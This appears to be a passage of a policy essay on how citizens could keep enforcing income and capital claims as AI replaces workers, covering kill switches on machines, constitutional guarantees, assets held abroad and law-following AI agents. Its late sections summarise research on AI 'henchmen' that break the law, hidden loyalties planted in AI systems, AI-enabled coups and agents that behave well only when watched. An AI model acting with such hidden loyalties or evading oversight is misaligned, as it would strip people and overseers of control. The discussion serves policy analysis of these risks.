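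The expulsion probably didn't cause all of this. Amin's soldiers had been killing people since his coup, so the same lawlessness may explain both the expulsion and the later robberies. Much of the economic damage came from losing the people who knew how to run the businesses, as it did in Germany. The Ugandan Asians' case also shows that being useful doesn't guarantee that an owner's property is safe, since the government took their businesses even though they were worth far more to the country in their hands than in the new owners'.

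### When shared law would protect small owners

The clearest example of seizures harming other owners comes from Portugal. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how the Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. People who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The German decree of 1941 largely prevented harm from spreading through debts in this way by letting creditors claim against the seized property.

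Small owners would therefore be safer if taking their property also cost strong owners money. A saver's shares in an index fund are the same shares that rich investors hold, and a law that canceled them might alarm the whole stock market. Fewer strangers have a financial stake in a cottage or a farm, although a bank with a mortgage on it would object if the government took it without paying off the loan.

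Whether other owners oppose a law that takes property also depends on how clearly it separates them from its victims. German industrialists could see that the laws against Jews didn't apply to them. If a government instead took the property of everyone with less than $100,000, people with $200,000 might oppose the law for fear that the limit would rise. Wealth varies gradually among people, so owners in the middle would have some reason to defend those below them. The line between people and AIs would be as clear as the one the Nazis drew, and an AI would have no reason to fear that a law taking people's property would be extended to it.

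Rules against singling people out would help if courts enforced them. The American constitution forbids Congress to punish named people or groups without a trial, and requires compensation when the government takes private property. Under such rules, a government that wants one group's land must either pay for it or pass a general law that strong owners might resist. The rules are much less useful against a fixed charge that only small owners would struggle to pay, or against a government that can appoint new judges.

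The argument is most convincing for ordinary shares when several strong owners compete and none of them can change the law alone. It is much weaker for someone who depends on a basic income, because the state can cut her payments without affecting a rich owner's property. The rich owner would probably even pay less tax as a result.

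## Can claims be designed so that holders keep some means of enforcing them?

A person who lives on a basic income has nothing to withhold if the state cuts it. Some schemes would give her more bargaining power. Trammell and Ho rank both public funds and directly owned shares above a basic income on their scale of control.

The scale extends further in both directions. Philanthropy ranks lowest, because owners pay only as long as they want to. Universal basic capital with a switch ranks highest. Each citizen would own some equipment or buildings, along with a device to direct them, shut them down or destroy them.

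The order isn't strict, since a fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could, and a shareholder without voting rights controls very little. Trammell and Ho offer the switch mainly to show how far control could go, and admit it might sound cartoonish.

### Should the state hand out control or cash?

Even if people need control over capital, the state could pay them cash and let them buy it. One person might choose a family farm and another some shares, while a third might spend everything and trust that the next payment would come. Trammell and Ho consider the benefits of this freedom obvious, but they also see reasons for the state to hand out capital directly. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. The state can do some things more cheaply than individuals, such as buying into private companies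 or fitting switches to machines. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that gun owners protect their neighbors as well as themselves from oppression.

Giving people cash would do little to spread control. Suppose a share with a vote costs $105 and a share without one costs $100. A single household's vote almost never decides anything, so the household buys the cheaper share. If everyone does this, the public ends up with no votes, even though most people might gladly have paid $5 each to prevent it.

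### A switch instead of a strike

Under the switch proposal, companies would presumably run the machines and pay the citizens who owned them. If a company stopped paying, the owners could turn their machines off, though like strikers they would lose income until the dispute ended. The switches would restore some of W, the loss that recipients can impose on a payer by withholding what the payer needs.

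How much of holders' power to enforce their claims off switches restored would depend on the share of machines that had them. Suppose a law puts a switch on every existing machine but not on new ones, and the number of machines doubles every year. The switches then cover half of all machines after one year and an eighth after three. The machines without switches could also replace the ones that holders turned off, and would do so faster each year.

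| Years after the law | Machines with a switch | Time to replace them if holders turned them off for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 year |
| 2 | 25% | 5 months |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 3% | 17 days |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12 hours |

Striking workers have never faced this problem on such a scale, because raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years.

Being able to switch off an eighth of the machines might still be enough to protect a modest claim. Suppose the machines produce $100,000 per person a year when the law takes effect, and the payers owe each person $20,000 a year. Turning them all off for three months would cost the payers $25,000 per person, more than a year's payments. Three years later, output is $800,000 per person, but the old machines still produce only $100,000 of it, so turning them off for three months still costs $25,000. The switches can still protect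 a claim to a fixed standard of living, but not a claim to a fifth of output, which is now $160,000 a year.

But old machines wear out. If their output fell by 30% a year, the rate at which AI chips lose value in Albrecht's example, they would produce only about $34,000 per person after three years. Turning them off for three months would then cost less than $9,000, too little to protect even the $20,000.

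Holders would have more power if their switches controlled something the other machines couldn't do without. In the winter of 1973–74, Britain's coal miners, about 1% of its workers, refused overtime and then went on strike. Most of the country's electricity came from coal, so the government limited most businesses to three days of power a week. It called an election over the dispute and lost. But when the miners struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations, and a year later the miners went back to work without an agreement. If holders had switches on power plants or data centers, companies could likewise build spare capacity before cutting payments.

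### Removing, buying and misusing switches

Remote switches can already enforce claims, but the stronger party usually holds them. Some American car lenders install a device that lets them stop a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. The borrower drives the car every day, but she could lose it if she removes the device.

Citizens would be in a worse position than the lenders, because companies would keep the machines in their own buildings, where their engineers could cut the switches out. AI software is even harder to control, because a company whose chip is switched off can run a copy of the software on a chip that has no switch. A government could ban both practices, but citizens would then depend on its inspectors, and a government that wanted to cut their payments might not send any.

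Owners would be harder to remove if their machines stopped unless they renewed permission, say once a month. A company could then no longer simply cut off an owner and keep the machine running. But the machines would also stop whenever owners died, forgot to renew or lost their passwords, and a company could still replace these machines with ordinary ones.

A payer would find it easier to target the holders than the hardware. It could buy the switches from people who needed money, much as Russian investment funds collected vouchers, or threaten anyone who used one. Everyone can see which machine has stopped, so its owner couldn't stay anonymous as a voter can in a secret ballot.

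Switches could also do great harm by accident. Suppose 100 people share control of a power station, and each has a 1% chance in any year of pressing the switch by mistake or in anger. If any one of them can stop the station, the chance of a shutdown each year is 63%. If ten must press, and they act independently, the chance falls below one in ten million. But in a real dispute where each was 20% likely to press, at least ten almost certainly would. Requiring ten presses would also make it harder to tell who had pressed.

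But their choices might not be independent. A rumor could lead many people to use their switches at once, and a threat could stop all of them from doing so. A hacker or enemy government that found a flaw in the device could stop every station. Trammell and Ho warn that carelessly building destruction devices into important infrastructure would create immense risks. Switches that can only pause a machine would reduce the danger, but a country whose hospitals ran on those machines might still find a long pause intolerable.

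### Constitutions and votes

People could instead rely on legal protections such as a constitutional guarantee. This works only if governments obey the constitution and can't easily change it. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund but not the dividend, and India's parliament ended the privy purses, the payments promised to former princes, by amending the constitution.

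A stronger clause would require the holders' own agreement to any change. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Similarly, a country could allow cuts to adults' payments only if a referendum of all adults approved them. This would help as long as the votes were counted honestly and the government accepted the result.

A guarantee also has to be written so that it keeps its value over time. Since 1791, the American constitution has promised a jury in federal civil cases involving more than twenty dollars. That was a substantial sum then, but the figure has never changed, and inflation has made it trivial. Inflation would also erode a constitutional payment fixed in dollars.

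Voting shares could protect people without any government payment, but only if the votes can affect a company's decisions. Ordinary buyers of Anthropic's stock, for example, can't outvote the founders' special share. Delaware law gives a separate class of stock some protection, because a company generally needs the class's approval to weaken its special rights. Citizens could hold such a class, with the power to veto new shares or a move abroad. But they would have to vote to use that power, and individual investors in American companies vote only about 30% of their shares. A public fund could vote on everyone's behalf, but people would then depend on the state again to exercise their rights as shareholders. Delaware's legislature could also change the law that protects the class.

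### Assets in several countries

Someone whose government might seize her savings could keep part of them abroad. Suppose every country has a 2% chance each year of seizing all the savings within its borders. Over 50 years, someone with all her savings in one country has a 64% chance of losing everything. If she spreads them over ten countries that act independently, that chance falls to about 1%. On average she still loses 64% of her money, but she is almost certain to keep some.

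Real countries may not act independently. If automation gave governments everywhere the same reason to stop caring about small owners, several might seize savings within a few years of each other. A government could also tax its citizens' foreign assets or order them to bring the money home. Most of the valuable machines might be in two or three countries, so a saver would have to choose between spreading savings across many countries for safety and concentrating them in those few for growth.

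A saver who keeps money abroad also has to be able to get it back from whoever holds it. Before the Second World War, many European Jews put money in Swiss banks, out of the Nazis' reach. After the war, some banks asked heirs for death certificates, which the Nazis had not issued for people they murdered in the camps. The largest banks did not agree to a settlement until 1998, when they agreed to pay $1.25 billion. Keeping savings abroad can protect them from the saver's own government, but she then depends on the courts of a country where she cannot vote.

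### An AI that acts for the holder

Courts protect people who can afford to use them. Few people would sue over a missing payment of $29, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might do it for a few cents. In the Cobell case, the American government controlled the only accounts of what it owed people. Agents could prevent this by keeping their own records of what a fund owed each person. They could also vote people's shares and warn them about proposed changes in the law.

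The agent would have to be loyal to the person, not to the company that supplied it. Lawyers and trustees have fiduciary duties, which oblige them to put a client's interests ahead of their own. Participants at an August 2025 workshop in Cambridge overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for such duties (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). They discussed whether the duties should fall on the company behind the chatbot or on the AI system itself.

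Such a duty would prevent some abuses, such as an agent advising people to accept a bad offer from its own maker. But the payer would have agents too, probably better ones, and could defend a million lawsuits as cheaply as people could file them. The company that supplied people's agents could also switch them off. Agents can help people use the rights they have, but even if an agent wins a judgment, it can't make anyone obey it.

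### Who commands the machines that enforce the law?

Every legal protection depends on police, officials and soldiers to enforce it, and they sometimes refuse illegal orders. In August 1991, when hard-line Soviet officials tried to take over the government, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that replaced these people might carry out such orders, depending on how their makers designed them.

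*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of AI agent, both loyal to the person they work for. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its boss and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to place duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights.

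They argue that existing penalties would not restrain AI officials. A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit, but an AI fears neither, and an AI henchman would care only about keeping its boss out of trouble. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who insulted a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights law. That law covers only a "person", so it doesn't apply to an AI warden, and in some states the prisoner can't sue the state either. Someone whose payments an AI official had illegally stopped might face the same limits on suing.

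Automated officials have already harmed people who depend on the state. From 2015, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average of their yearly income and automatically demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of them. Averaging often gave the wrong answer for people whose earnings varied from month to month. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt had no legal basis, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million. An official who followed the law should never have run this system, but recipients needed lawyers, journalists and a court to stop it.

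O'Keefe and colleagues would require governments to test AI agents before giving them powerful jobs, and to use only those that reliably follow the law. They don't favor a simple ban on government AI, partly because officials may need it to supervise private AI systems and rival countries might use it anyway. They concede that current training methods often fail to make AI systems obey their developers' limits. Tests can also miss an agent that behaves well only when watched.

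Law-following machines would protect people from illegal cuts but not from legal ones. They would have carried out Poland's pension transfer, for example. But they could still protect elections by refusing to arrest opposition candidates or keep a defeated government in office, and voters could then repeal a cut. So it matters more that the machines follow constitutional and criminal law than that they follow every regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues also give those areas priority.

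Agents could interpret the law differently from people or from one another. If a president claimed that an election result was fraudulent and a court disagreed, an agent would need some way to determine whom to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the AI forecast *AI 2027* that military systems could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, but this works only if there are still human soldiers.

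*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that the law may also permit things that become harmful when machines do them on a huge scale. It is usually legal to offer a poor person cash for her shares. A company whose AI agents made that offer to millions of people, each in the week she couldn't pay rent, might soon own most of the shares a government had handed out, without breaking any law.

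*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state or a company's leaders might replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Insiders at a developer might build in a hidden loyalty that goes unnoticed as the systems spread through the army and the civil service. A group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their systems to help with coups, outside experts to check for hidden loyalties, and several groups with different interests to share access to the strongest systems.

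Hidden loyalties are particularly dangerous because copies of an AI system behave alike. If someone plants a secret instruction in a system that controls ten thousand armed robots, all of them may obey it, whereas an officer who bribes one of ten thousand soldiers leaves the others able to refuse. Buying robots from several developers would reduce this risk, as long as no single official could command all of them and the developers didn't copy one another's flaws.

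### What has to be in place early

Trammell and Ho warn that the range of politically possible options may at some point shrink. Rules about armed machines are the most urgent, because people who want these rules can still rely on human soldiers and police to enforce them. Once machines had replaced most soldiers, whoever commanded the machines could refuse to give up control. An agreement to limit how many machines one person may command is therefore more useful if it is made before the army buys them.

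Switches could be introduced later than their rapid decline in the table suggests. When the stock of machines grows fast, new machines soon outnumber old ones, so a rule covering only old machines quickly loses coverage while a rule covering new ones quickly gains it. If a country waited three years and then required switches on every new machine, a stock that doubled yearly would be half covered after one more year and seven eighths covered after three. But the country would still need the power to impose the rule on the companies after waiting, and they would have a strong reason to resist it.

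People also have to move savings abroad early, since a government short of money may restrict transfers before it seizes anything. Voting rights are easiest to get when a company needs the public's money, as Anthropic did when it listed on the stock market. Once a company can pay for its own growth, the public has less to offer in exchange for votes, though a legislature could still change the law.

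Governments could wait to decide the size of a basic income, the choice of shares in a fund and the taxes that pay for them, as long as elections still decided who governs. Fixing these details in a constitution now would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much machines will produce or what will stay expensive. It would also be a mistake to fix the details of AI agents for small holders, since the agents improve every year, though people would need a lasting right to use them. Even a well-designed payment would be hard to defend if its recipients could no longer remove a government that cut it.
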